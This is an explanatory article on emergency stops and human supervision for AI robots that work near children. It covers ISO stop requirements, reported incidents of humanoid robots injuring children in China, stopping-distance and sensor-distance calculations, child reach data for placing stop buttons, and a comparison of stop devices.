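# Emergency stops and human control for AI robots used around children

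## What an emergency stop is and why children change its design

An emergency stop, commonly called a kill switch, ends a machine's dangerous motion after one human action, usually pressing a red button. Factory machines have had emergency stops for decades. Robots whose actions are chosen wholly or partly by AI software, formally called embodied AI systems, now also work outside factories. They teach, perform, play and do chores close to children, and some of these robots have injured children.

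The people around such a robot vary by setting. A school has a class of pupils and one teacher, who is busy teaching. A museum has visitors of all ages who come and go, and an attendant who may be watching several rooms. At a show, performers share the stage with the robot, an operator runs it from the wings, and children sit in the front row. A clinic session usually has one child, a therapist and perhaps a parent. At home there may be no trained person, only parents, siblings, grandparents and friends who have come to play. All of them are participants, meaning anyone within the robot's reach or responsible for someone who is. The mix will probably widen, since developers intend humanoid robots for hospitals, schools and homes as well as warehouses (van der Hoeven, *IEEE Report Calls for New Standards to Safely Integrate Humanoid Robots*).

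Most robot safety rules come from industry and were written for people quite unlike children. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes many of them. ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1, applies to workplaces that exclude the public and whose operators are working adults. A separate standard, ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014), covers robots that serve people of any age or capability outside factories, but excludes robot toys.

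### The vocabulary of stopping

| Term | Meaning | Example near a child |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | One human action ends dangerous motion and overrides every other command | A museum attendant hits the red button as an arm swings toward a girl leaning over the rope |
| Protective stop | The robot's safety system triggers a stop by itself | A toddler crawls into a sensor's field and a delivery robot halts |
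| Pause | An ordinary stop that anyone may request, with no suggestion of an emergency | A boy in therapy wants a break, and the therapist halts the robot |
| Enabling device | A control that a person must hold for the robot to move | A teacher lets go of a grip and the arm handing out blocks stops |
| Reset | A deliberate act that ends a stop and permits a restart without causing one | An operator checks that no child's hand is in the gripper, then releases the button; the robot stays still |
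| Stop category 0 | Power goes off at once | A tabletop robot goes limp in mid-wave and its arm drops beside a child |
| Stop category 1 | The robot halts under control, then loses power | A classroom robot brakes in front of a pupil, then its motors go dead |
| Stop category 2 | The robot halts under control and keeps its power | A dancing robot freezes and holds its pose while a child crosses the stage |
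| Safe state | The condition in which a stopped robot can harm nobody | A humanoid stands stably, its grip on a child's sleeve released |
| Span of control | The machines, or parts of a machine, that one stop device halts | One button halts both robots in a school play |
| Stopping time | The time from the first sign of danger to the end of motion, including the human's share | A parent needs one second to react and press, and the robot half a second to halt |

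In industrial usage, IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, lists a protective stop as the intended result of the enabling function in ISO 10218-2, so a person can also trigger one. Many enabling devices have three positions, and the robot can move only while the device is held in the middle one. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either.

A pause lets people stop the robot without declaring an emergency. ISO's industrial standard also has a "normal stop", and an annex in ISO (2025) matches normal, operational and emergency stops to separate EU requirements for machinery. A child who is bored, uneasy or needs the toilet should get a pause without argument. But designers often run a pause through the robot's ordinary software, which may be the part that has failed, so anyone who suspects danger should use the emergency stop first.

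The three stop categories come from IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, and they describe how a machine stops, whatever the reason. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives an uncontrolled stop as its example of category 0, in which the power is cut and the machine keeps moving under momentum and gravity until it comes to rest. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to keep people out of the zone while a machine coasts down, but a seven-year-old may not stay clear. In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the machine before the power is cut. On the IRC5, a controller for industrial robots, the power goes off after about one second, according to the manual's section *Protective stop and emergency stop*.

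Category 2 is a doubtful choice for an emergency stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes an arm that keeps to its planned path as it slows and whose drives stay powered afterwards. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's glossary entry, rules this category out for stopping in the event of danger. A vendor's glossary is weak evidence, but the published overview of ISO's emergency stop standard also lists only categories 0 and 1, probably because a powered motor can move again if the software makes an error. Category 2 therefore suits a pause better than an emergency, though the choice is harder for a robot that falls over without power.

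### What ISO requires of an emergency stop

The core rules are in clause 4.1.1 of ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). They apply to all machines except those that are hand-held or hand-operated and those where a stop would not reduce the risk. ISO 13482 incorporates the rules by reference, so they also apply to robots in homes.

A single human action must be enough to trigger an emergency stop. That excludes a passcode, a confirmation box or an app that somebody must first find on a phone. The control can be a button, but ANSI, the American standards institute, also lists wires, ropes, bars, handles and foot pedals.

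The emergency stop must work at all times and in every operating mode, and it must override everything else the machine does. On an AI robot, no output of the AI model and no command from a remote operator may override the stop. ISO's one reservation is that the stop must not impair other protective functions, such as the release of trapped people. If a robot has a mechanism for freeing a caught hand, it must keep working after somebody presses the button.

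Once active, the stop holds until a person resets it by hand. Until then, no start command affects the stopped operations, and the reset itself must not start the machine. This lets a teacher turn away from the robot to look after a crying child. ISO does not count an emergency stop as a measure against unexpected start-up, so an adult who wants to clean or repair the mechanism needs another way to isolate it.

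Stopping must also create no new hazard and need no further intervention. ISO lets the designer choose the rate of deceleration, the stop category or a fixed shutdown sequence, and add other actions such as reversing the motion. These added actions matter near children because a robot arm that only stops while pinning a hand to a table will keep crushing it.

The clause's final requirement, and the one that matters most for a child, is that the designer must ensure that a decision to use the stop "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". A trained technician might cope with a stop that must not be pressed while the robot is lifting something, but a six-year-old cannot, and a frightened parent probably cannot either. Every such condition leaves the person at the button a second or less to handle a problem that the designer had months to solve. If pressing the stop can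 drop a load on somebody, the remedy is to change the robot or keep it away from children, not to teach children when they shouldn't press it.

ISO presumably had physical effects in mind. Children may also worry that the robot will break, that the teacher will be angry, or that the show will end because of them. Applying the rule to these worries goes slightly beyond its text. Nobody should be scolded for pressing the stop in good faith. Some children will certainly press it for fun, but a false alarm only takes a few minutes and a reset, whereas hesitating to press could mean someone loses a finger. False alarms are therefore worth accepting as long as the stop itself is harmless. That is not yet a safe assumption for humanoids. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* ranks falls as their top safety concern and finds that no current standard fully addresses them.

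### Why a stop never replaces other protection

ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary protective measure and forbids designers from using it as a substitute for safeguards. This rule reflects the order in which designers address hazards. They first remove hazards from the machine itself, which engineers call inherently safe design. They then use safeguards and complementary measures to deal with the hazards that remain. Instructions and warnings come last. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft revision of ISO 13482, applies this order to each hazard, including those from the robot's shape, its start-up, its autonomous decisions and people's failure to notice the robot.

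A safely designed robot for handing toys to small children would have motors too weak to break a finger, a padded shell and no gaps in its joints that a finger fits into. A sensor that stops the arm when a face comes close is a safeguard. The emergency stop is for hazards that these measures miss. The instructions might also tell the teacher how many children may stand around the robot at once.

The order follows from how much each measure depends on somebody reacting. A weak motor protects a child even when nobody is watching. An emergency stop works only after someone has noticed the danger, decided to act, reached the device and pressed it, and the robot has come to rest. IBF Solutions gives 250 millimetres per second as the highest "reduced speed" that ISO 10218-2 allows. If an adult takes one second to react, an arm moving at that speed travels 25 centimetres in the meantime. Instructions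 depend on people even more, because somebody has to read and remember them. A warning label is of no use to a three-year-old, so nearly all the protection for young children has to come from design, safeguards and the adults present.

Engineers in industry also expect an automatic protective stop to be more reliable than an emergency stop button. In IBF Solutions' table, the default performance level is c for an emergency stop and d for a protective stop, on a scale from a to e, with e the most dependable. These defaults assume a workplace without the public, so level c looks more like a minimum than a target where there is no fence and no trained operator.

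### Adults in the loop, on the loop and merely in the room

With a human in the loop, a person must perform each of the robot's actions or approve it beforehand, as when a therapist taps a tablet to allow each gesture. If the person does nothing, the robot stays still. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so it carries on if the person does nothing. An enabling device combines features of both, since the robot chooses its own movements but makes them only while somebody holds the control.

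These terms do not exactly match ISO's. ISO distinguishes manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes by how much a human takes part in the robot's task, not by whether anyone is watching. A robot in autonomous mode may have an attentive supervisor beside it or nobody watching it.

An adult who is merely present is not supervising the robot in either sense. ISO defines an operator as a person "designated" to start, monitor and stop the robot, among other duties, so a useful test is whether the adult has been given that job. A father reading his phone on the sofa has not, and he is not monitoring anything and may have no stop within reach. A teacher with 25 pupils can begin a lesson on the loop and be merely present a minute later, when two children start to quarrel at the back. A safety plan that assumes she supervises the robot throughout the lesson is therefore wrong for most of that time.

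### How children differ from the adults in the standards

Some differences come from size. A button at an adult's chest height is above a four-year-old's head, and a robot's hand at an adult's waist is level with that child's face. Because a child's arms are shorter, the child has to come closer to the robot to press a button on its body. A child's fingers fit into gaps too narrow for an adult's. A child may lack the strength to push a stiff button or pull free of a grip, and a blow that would bruise an adult can injure a child more seriously. Children also run and turn without warning. ISO's list of hazards for designers to consider includes people who jump in front of the robot from the side, as well as differences in users' knowledge, experience and physical condition.

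Designers have few figures to work from when children are involved. When ISO 13482 appeared in 2014, there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury in a collision, and the research on pain tolerance that ISO mentions concerned adults. ISO told designers to check whether its data on body dimensions and on how fast people approach a machine suit children, and said future editions might include fuller figures for them. The 2024 draft repeats the warning. By June 2026 the new edition, ISO's *Robotics*, had reached the approval phase. A draft standard for household robots, VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), covers hazards to "all persons". Until child-specific limits exist, designers have no good grounds for assuming that a force or distance taken from an adult table protects a five-year-old.

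Children also behave differently from adults. A curious child pokes at joints, climbs on the base and presses the red button to see what it does. Many children treat a robot as a companion and may trust it more than its engineering justifies, which brings them closer to it and could make them slower to stop it. Young children understand danger less well, and may not realise that an arm at rest can start to move or that a robot with a friendly voice can have strong motors.

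The law also treats children and factory workers differently. A factory worker is a trained adult who can agree to some remaining risk. A young child generally can't legally consent, so a parent or guardian consents instead, often relying on what a school or company tells them. Other people also make the readiness decision, the judgement that a particular robot may operate near particular children, in a given place and for a given activity. The child can still refuse, and letting anyone request a pause means that refusal takes effect immediately.

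## Injuries to children and what a stop button could have prevented

### The kick in Xiangyang

On 12 November 2025 a kindergarten in Xiangyang, a city in central China, took its pupils to the local science museum to watch a robot perform. At about 10:15 a humanoid made by Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four milk teeth and needed three stitches.

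The girl's mother described the museum's camera footage of the kick to 紫牛新闻 for *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落 赔偿金额中未来美容修复成争议焦点* (2026), the most detailed account of the case. A staff member was controlling the robot as it came towards the children standing around it. It took two steps forward, lifted a leg and spun. The girl stood still throughout. The foot hit the left side of her upper lip and knocked her down. One front tooth came out immediately, followed by a second that the kick had loosened. Two more came out during later treatment because the blow had damaged her gums. She ate mostly liquid food for months and still has a visible scar after five laser sessions.

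According to the mother, there was no rigid barrier, no warning line and nobody keeping the children back. The museum's published replies don't dispute this. A museum official said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. The operator worked full-time for Hefei Anda Chuangzhan Technology, the company that runs the museum under contract. On the official's account, the operator ordered a kick, or started a routine that contained one, while a child was within range, and the robot did not go out of control.

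The museum also said that the robot was in training and rehearsal, not a scheduled public show, when it kicked the child. 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026) reported that local officials repeated this. The timing gives the claim some support, because the museum announced the formal opening of its humanoid exhibit on 12 December 2025, a month after the injury. But it is a weak defence, because operators rehearse to find their mistakes, which makes a rehearsal a worse time than a finished show to have five-year-olds near the robot.

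The family disputed the rehearsal claim. The mother presented a promotional video from September 2025 in which the museum's director invited the public to dance with robots. The museum replied that those robots were rented and that it later bought the one that kicked her daughter. The family also asked repeatedly for the operator's qualifications and training records, the robot's logs and any investigation report, but had received none of them by late August 2026. Without the logs, outsiders can't tell which command the operator gave or whether the software contributed. Reporters also didn't establish whether anybody tried to stop the robot or had a stop button within reach.

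The two sides argued about money for nine months. The parents put past and future costs at more than 420,000 yuan, then asked for 150,000. On 8 August 2026 the operating company offered 20,000 yuan on top of medical bills, calling it humanitarian aid, and the family refused. Later that month the story became national news, and on 27 August the company announced a settlement on undisclosed terms. Officials said the next day that the parents were satisfied.

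The injury therefore happened nine months before most people heard of it, and some records have the date wrong. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. Its entry, *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China*, is dated 29 August 2026 and doesn't give the date of the kick. Anyone who orders incidents by the monitor's dates will place this one after the Shaanxi and Urumqi injuries, although it came before both.

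### Urumqi, Shaanxi and Stanford

The other cases are less well documented, and much of what circulates about them comes from one side or from people interpreting a video.

On 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, a humanoid robot in a blue clown wig was performing martial arts at an amusement park in the Urumqi botanical garden when it spun and kicked a boy in the stomach. A video shows the kick and the boy doubling over. Several outlets reported that he was not seriously injured. There was no rigid barrier, and many children were watching from close by, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026).

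The cause of the kick is still unknown. The parents said that staff were controlling the robot and showed no concern afterwards, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) from RT en Español, part of Russia's state broadcaster. The mother also complained that staff were slow to react, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*, and the parents went to the police, according to TVB News's *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* describes the robot as only "likely" a Unitree G1 and lists the cause as not established. The subheading of Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026) says engineers confirmed that the robot worked "as intended", but no such engineer appears in the text.

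In the Shaanxi video, a humanoid robot dancing in a cordoned-off area swings its outstretched arms into a boy's face. NDTV (2026) reports that handlers pulled the robot away while it continued its routine, and dates the slap to 21 March 2026. That may only be the day the video appeared, since Complex's *Humanoid Robot Accidentally Slaps Boy During Public Demo in China* gives it as the date of the first post. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), a machine-written entry, places the slap in a shopping mall and attributes it to an AI malfunction, but gives no evidence of one. The robot may not have malfunctioned, since one playing back a fixed dance may have no way to detect people.

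A fourth Chinese case has had less attention but is more directly relevant to stopping a robot. In March 2026, four humanoids were performing on a stage behind a safety line at a mall in Linyi. Staff repeatedly warned people to keep away, but children climbed over to touch the robots, and one robot hit a boy with its leg during a martial arts sequence. Someone from the rental company said that once the robot has received a command, it cannot break off the performance in time, according to 第一财经's *湖北襄阳等地机器人表演伤人 谁该为安全兜底？* (2026).

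In the best-known earlier case, in July 2016, a K5 security robot, a wheeled machine weighing about 136 kilograms, was patrolling the Stanford Shopping Center in California when it collided with a 16-month-old boy. His parents said it knocked him down, ran over his foot and kept going. Knightscope, the robot's maker, said the robot swerved to avoid the boy, he ran backwards into it, and it stopped. Both sides agree that they collided and the boy fell. His injuries were minor. Headlines such as "Security Robot Rolls Over Child in Mall", the title of the AI Incident Database entry, match the parents' account.

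### How to calculate the stopping time

The stopping time is the sum of five intervals:

T = t1 + t2 + t3 + t4 + t5

A person takes time t1 to notice the danger, t2 to decide to act and t3 to reach and press the control. The signal then takes t4 to reach the motors or brakes, and the robot takes t5 to stop.

The robot does not slow down during the first four intervals. If it moves at a constant speed v, it covers v(t1 + t2 + t3 + t4) before it starts to brake. If it then slows at a constant rate a, braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/2a. The total stopping distance is:

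D = v(t1 + t2 + t3 + t4) + v²/2a

A designer can shorten t4 and improve the brakes, but the person's share is usually much larger. It also varies more, since somebody who hesitates can add seconds to t2.

The two examples below use assumed values because the news reports don't give the speed of a kick or anyone's reaction time. In the kick column, the operator is watching the robot with a thumb already on the control, which makes the button more likely to work in time. In the rolling robot example, the supervisor is an ordinary attentive adult with a stop device close at hand.

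| Quantity | Kick | Rolling robot |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the child | 0.5 m | 2 m |
| Speed, v | 3 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Notice, t1 | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Decide, t2 | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Press, t3 | 0.1 s | 0.4 s |
| Signal delay, t4 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Deceleration, a | 20 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Braking time, t5 | 0.15 s | 0.5 s |
| Stopping time, T | 0.75 s | 2.0 s |
| Stopping distance, D | about 2.0 m | about 0.9 m |

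### A kick from half a metre away

Three metres per second is a modest speed for a kick. A leg 60 centimetres long reaches it by swinging at less than one turn per second.

At 3 metres per second, the foot reaches a child half a metre away in 0.17 seconds, before the operator has noticed the danger. The foot would travel 1.8 metres in the 0.6 seconds before the robot starts to brake, and about 0.2 metres more during braking. That is about two metres in total, four times the space available. Better equipment would not prevent the impact, because even if the operator needed only 0.2 seconds in all and the robot then stopped instantly, the foot would travel 60 centimetres.

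The robots were already moving before these kicks. In Xiangyang, the robot approached and took two steps before it lifted its leg. If those steps took a second or more, someone who saw the first one as dangerous and pressed a stop could have prevented the injury. According to the museum, the operator thought the distance was safe, so he had no reason to press anything. A teacher who saw the robot walk up to the children would probably have taken it for part of the show, so a button within her reach would have given her only a small chance to prevent the kick.

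In Linyi, the danger was visible for longer. Staff knew that children were climbing over the line, and they could have halted the show until everyone was back behind it. An ordinary pause would have been enough before the leg began to swing. If the robot really could not stop partway through its routine, it lacked the emergency stop that ISO requires. However, stopping it mid-kick might have made it fall.

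A stop button can also prevent a robot from hitting someone again. The Shaanxi robot kept dancing after it hit the boy, and handlers had to pull it away by hand while it was still moving. At a school sports day in Xinjiang in May 2026, a robot tripped, fell and then kicked from the ground while the performers backed away, NDTV reported. Pressing a stop button after the fall could have ended the kicking.

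### A robot rolling at half a metre per second

Suppose a delivery robot rolls across a classroom towards a toddler sitting on the floor two metres away. With the values in the table, it covers 0.75 metres before it starts to brake and 0.125 metres while braking. It stops more than a metre from the child.

The robot takes 2.25 seconds to cover that metre, so the adult can take up to 2.25 seconds longer and still prevent the collision. If she looks down at a worksheet for three seconds, the robot hits the child. It also hits the child if the only button is on a wall four metres away, because walking there takes about two and a half seconds.

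The calculation also assumes that the child stays still. If the toddler gets up and walks towards the robot at one metre per second, the two meet after 1.3 seconds, before the robot has begun to brake. According to Knightscope, something similar happened at Stanford, though the boy there ran. Even if the parents' account is correct, a stop button would probably have made little difference in that mall. The K5 patrols alone, and the nearest adults were shoppers who had no reason to know whether it had a stop button or where to find it.

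So a stop button may work when the robot is slow, the child is some distance away, and an adult is watching and can reach the button. Of these conditions, the designer completely controls only the robot's speed.

### How far away to detect a running child

An automatic stop removes the human intervals, but a sensor still has to detect a child early enough. Engineers calculate how far from a hazard to place it with a formula from ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards:

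S = K·T + C

S is the minimum distance between the hazard and the point of detection, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from detection until the machine stops. C allows for how far somebody can reach past the detection point before the sensor responds. The current edition, from 2024, splits C into two terms, one for this reach and one for other allowances such as measurement error, but the calculation is otherwise the same.

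For a person on foot, the approach speed K is 1.6 metres per second, a brisk adult walk. If the sensor and the robot together need half a second to respond and stop, and C is 0.85 metres, a standard allowance for an adult's arm, then the minimum distance S is 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.85, or 1.65 metres. A five-year-old can run at about four metres per second, which raises S to 2.85 metres.

| Time to stop, T | Adult walking at 1.6 m/s | Child running at 4 m/s |
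|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1.65 m | 2.85 m |
| 1 s | 2.45 m | 4.85 m |
| 2 s, with a person pressing the stop | 4.05 m | 8.85 m |

The two seconds in the bottom row come from the rolling robot. If a supervisor has to spot the danger instead of a sensor, a running child has to be almost nine metres away when the supervisor first notices it. Few classrooms or living rooms have that much space, and a child who runs out from behind a sofa may be one metre away.

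The reach allowance C should stay at the adult value even though a child's arm is shorter, because adults walk up to the robot too. Running speed makes a larger difference. A designer who copies the approach speed K from the standard will place the sensor more than a metre too close, even in the best case.

The formula also assumes the hazard stays in one place. A humanoid's danger zone moves with it and extends as far as its foot or hand can reach. In Xiangyang, those two steps brought the children within the robot's reach. The designer should therefore measure S from the furthest point any part of the robot could reach during its routine, and add the robot's stopping distance if it can walk towards people.

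### Contact limits come from adults

If neither a person nor a sensor can always prevent contact, the robot has to be gentle enough not to cause harm. The published limits for harmless contact are based on data from adults.

The main force limits appeared in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with employees, and are now also in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2. They allow a steady force of 110 newtons on the abdomen and twice that in a brief impact. The steady limit for the face is 65 newtons, with no allowance for a brief impact. The accompanying pressure limits come from an experiment in which researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. Steady and brief contact need separate limits because a trapped body part cannot move away, as happened when a chess robot in Moscow held and broke a boy's finger in 2022.

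A robot's kick could far exceed the ISO limit for contact with an adult's abdomen. ISO models the abdomen as a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, so the limit of 220 newtons for brief contact corresponds to an energy of 220² / (2 × 10,000), or about 2.4 joules. If the moving part of the robot's leg acts like a two-kilogram mass, then at three metres per second it carries ½ × 2 × 3², or nine joules, almost four times the adult limit. The true figure for a G1 could be higher or lower, since the whole machine weighs about 35 kilograms and the effective mass depends on the pose.

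Scaling these numbers down by body weight does not give a reliable limit for a five-year-old. A child's ribs bend more than an adult's, the head is larger relative to the body, and a robot's arm is more likely to hit the face, which has no permitted value for a brief impact.

There is some evidence about children, but most of it concerns serious injury rather than pain. Car makers use child crash-test dummies, with injury limits for each age group. US rules require power windows with automatic reversal to reverse before they squeeze an object with 100 newtons of force. That limit is meant largely to protect trapped children, but it was designed for windows. The closest evidence for robots comes from crash tests by Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), who drove a service robot into child and adult dummies. At 3.1 metres per second, they estimated the child's risk of serious injury at 50% for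 the chest, 20% for the neck and 14% for the head. They calculated that the risk would fall below 5% if the impact speed stayed under 1.5 metres per second or if the robot had enough padding.

That last figure is useful for ruling designs out. A robot that could hit a child faster than 1.5 metres per second needs a very good justification. A slower one isn't automatically acceptable, because a 4% risk of serious injury is far too high for a school, and tests on a dummy don't measure pain. For now, designers can keep well below the adult figures and avoid any planned contact with a child's head.

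### What has to protect a child when nobody can stop the robot

The stopping-distance formula also gives the highest speed at which a human could still stop a limb within half a metre. That speed is about 0.8 metres per second for the quick operator from the kick example, and about 0.33 for the ordinary adult, who needs a second and a half before braking begins. ISO's reduced speed for industrial robots, 0.25 metres per second, is below both. Faster limb movements near a child need protection that doesn't depend on a human reaction.

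Speed is the easiest thing to limit, and the robot should enforce the limit in its safety controls rather than in the AI software that plans its movements. Weaker motors and lighter limbs are the next easiest changes. Zhou Di, an engineer on a Chinese government panel of experts, told 第一财经 that many entertainment shows leave robots' force and range of movement at their maximum because it looks better. He recommends mandatory limits on both for any humanoid that performs in public.

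The movements a robot is programmed to make matter as much as its motors. Near a five-year-old, a wave or a bow can serve any purpose that a spinning kick could. The manager of one Chinese amusement park told 中国新闻周刊 that his robots may not make large, fast movements while they interact with children, and that staff clear the crowd before any big move. This is a good rule, but it depends on staff remembering it. A better design would lock the fast movements whenever a sensor detects anyone within the distance S, and an operator should not be able to override the lock from the handset.

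Such a lock has to act before the movement begins. Suppose a sensor detects the child only once the kick is under way, and the motors start to brake 0.1 seconds later. A foot moving at three metres per second would travel 0.525 metres before stopping, so it would still hit a child half a metre away. By then it would have slowed to about one metre per second and have a ninth of its original energy, which would reduce the injury.

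A collision in California shows the same effect at larger scale. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked car near an elementary school in Santa Monica at drop-off time. The child had minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 miles per hour (7.6 metres per second) to under 6 (2.7 metres per second) before contact, which removed at least seven eighths of its kinetic energy. No emergency button could have done this, because if a remote supervisor had needed 1.5 seconds to press one, the car would have travelled more than 11 metres before it began to brake. Waymo's own model estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour, though a company's estimate in its own defence calls for some caution. The car still hit the child, and driving more slowly before the child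 appeared would have helped more than better brakes.

Zhou warned that a show can't rely on the robot to recognise danger, because people in a crowd block its sensors and children run out suddenly. For routines in which the robot kicks or swings its arms, he recommended a rigid barrier with a set viewing distance.

In the Chinese cases, Xiangyang and Urumqi reportedly had no barrier. Shaanxi had a cordon, but the robot's arm still reached a boy, so either the cordon was too close or the robot could travel too far. Linyi had a line that children climbed over. A barrier near children therefore has to be rigid, too hard for a small child to climb over or crawl under, and far enough away that the robot can't reach across it. Any gaps in it also have to be narrow. ISO 13857, the standard for keeping people's limbs out of danger zones, applies mainly to people aged 14 and over, but it includes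 separate figures for younger children who reach through openings.

The robot's movement also needs a limit, since a barrier doesn't help if a 35-kilogram humanoid walks into it and topples over. Beijing has begun a trial in which robots at commercial shows must stay inside an electronic fence, with a safety officer present. The fence should stop the robot early enough to keep the full distance S between the robot's furthest reach and the front row.

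The shows in Xiangyang have continued. In August 2026, museum staff said the Unitree robot generally dances and makes simple gestures, which is safer than doing a spinning kick in front of a kindergarten class. But the Shaanxi robot was also dancing when it hit the boy, so the museum still needs a barrier and a limit on the speed of the robot's arms.

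## Putting a stop within reach of everyone present

Adding stop devices can save the time it takes to walk to a distant button. The most thorough version lets every participant stop the robot, including each child, the teacher and the parent at the back of the room. Everyone within the robot's reach must be able to stop it without relying on someone else, though they don't each need to hold a button.

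### The case for letting everyone stop the robot

Several groups have recommended or built parts of this principle. Voltbro, which makes a classroom robot, comes close to the full principle. Its *Security Guide* tells everyone who works with the robot to memorise where its emergency plug is and practise pulling it out, and asks teachers to take pupils through the main points. In *CALM* (2026), a robot approached seated people, who each pressed a mouse button when they wanted it to stop. *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions* (2024) told children that they could pause the session and stop or skip activities, depending on how they felt. Those children met the robot over a video call, so these options protected their comfort rather than their physical safety.

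ISO's emergency stop standard partly supports putting a stop within everyone's reach. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch maker's guide that quotes the standard at length, says a stop must be directly accessible to the operator and "others who could need to actuate" it, and safe for them to use. Those others are presumably nearby workers in a factory, but in a classroom they clearly include a child whose sleeve is caught in a gripper.

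One argument for the principle is that the person in danger often notices first. A child feels a grip tighten before a teacher across the room can see anything wrong. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes a near miss that partly supports this, from workshops in which professional dancers improvised with robot arms while other team members held the stop buttons. During a test, one dancer was leaning back on cushions when the nearby robot arm began to move unexpectedly. The dancer drew both arms in and glanced at the woman holding the button. Nine seconds later the robot arm came close to the dancer's thigh, and the woman pressed the button.

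The button holder had been following the arm too, so it isn't clear that the dancer noticed first. But the dancer was already uneasy and had to wait until somebody else was uneasy enough to act. Sometimes the person in danger notices nothing. The girl in Xiangyang stood still until the foot hit her, so a button in her hand would probably have made no difference.

Operator error is a better-supported reason to give everyone present a stop. The museum in Xiangyang said the operator had misjudged the distance. In the dance workshop, someone had replayed a recording from one arm on the other arm, which had different furniture around it. In March 2026, a dancing robot knocked tableware off a table at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. Employees said a colleague had started the high-energy routine by accident, according to ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino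 restaurant after causing chaos* (2026). Someone who has just given a wrong command may need a moment to realise it, and if that person has the only stop, everyone else has to wait for them to use it.

The remaining argument, that a stop costs little compared with an injury, depends on how many needless stops the extra buttons cause.

### How high to mount a button

ISO recommends placing hand-operated stops 0.6 to 1.7 metres above the floor. *Anthropometric Database of the Preschool Children from 2 to 6 Years* (Cheng, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) gives measurements of 5,772 children in Taiwan, including how high each could raise a closed fist while standing and sitting. US accessibility guidance, reproduced in Corada's *2010 ADA Standards for Accessible Design Pocket Guide*, gives a maximum height for coat hooks, lockers and controls that mainly children use.

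| Age | Standing reach, average | Standing reach that 95% of children exceed | Average reach from a small chair | Average reach from the floor | US guidance, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (boys) | 1.12 m | 1.03 m | 0.95 m | 0.70 m | 0.915 m |
| 5 (girls) | 1.27 m | 1.16 m | 1.03 m | 0.78 m | 1.015 m |
| 8 (estimate) | 1.44 m | 1.32 m | 1.22 m | 0.87 m | 1.015 m |

The chair figures assume seats 25 centimetres high, a common height in Taiwanese kindergartens, for the younger children and 35 centimetres high for the eight-year-old. Except for the US figure, the bottom-row figures are scaled up from the proportions of six-year-old girls to a height of 127 centimetres, so they are only a rough guide. At three and four, boys reach about a centimetre higher than girls.

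A button at 1.5 metres is well within ISO's range, but the average eight-year-old can't reach it. The figures in the table overstate how high a button can be for children to use it, because they are for an arm stretched straight up, a position in which nobody can push hard. The US limits are lower partly because they apply to reaching forwards or sideways. A child can push best at about shoulder height, which is 0.78 metres for the three-year-old boys and 0.88 metres for the five-year-old girls.

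A height of about 0.75 metres therefore suits nearly everyone. It is within ISO's recommended range, a standing three-year-old can lean on the button, a child on a chair can reach it, and an adult only has to lower a hand. But kindergarten groups often sit on the floor, where the average three-year-old can't reach that high. These groups need an additional device at about 35 centimetres, the average shoulder height of a three-year-old sitting on the floor. It would be below ISO's range, but everybody else could still use the button at 0.75 metres.

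School bags, toy trolleys and toddlers are more likely to hit low buttons by accident. ISO tells designers to prevent this mainly by placing the button well, for example away from busy routes, and to use a protective collar only if nothing else works. This makes sense around children too, because a collar that keeps a bag off the button may also block the fist of a child with poor aim.

ISO's rules on appearance suit children better than its height range does. The button has to be red, on a yellow background where practicable, and should carry no words or symbols. IDEC explains that people may hesitate over text they can't read. A four-year-old who can't read is therefore at no disadvantage. Many toys in a playroom are also red and yellow, so staff should keep similar-looking ones away from the stop.

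### Comparing the devices

| Device | Who can reach it | Force or skill | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the robot | People already beside it | A push on a target that may be moving | Bad wiring, or software that ignores the press | The robot keeps moving |
| Wall button | People near that wall | A firm push | Furniture blocks it, or its radio link to a mobile robot drops | Staff can see the furniture; a lost link shows only if the robot monitors it |
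| Pull cord | Anyone along its length, including on the floor | A grip and a tug | It goes slack or breaks | A proper cord switch detects this and stops the robot |
| Floor mat | Anyone who can step or roll onto it | Body weight, but no aim | The child is too light, or a bag holds it down | The robot ignores the child, or won't start |
| Worn or handheld wireless button | The person who has it | A small push, and remembering it is there | Flat battery, lost signal, or left in a coat | A monitored link stops the robot; a missing button may go unnoticed |
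| Phone app | Usually one adult | Unlock, find the screen, tap | Lock screen, crash or network fault | Nothing happens |
| Spoken command | Anyone who can speak and is close enough | Clear speech in a language the robot recognises | Noise, or a scream instead of the right word | The robot carries on |
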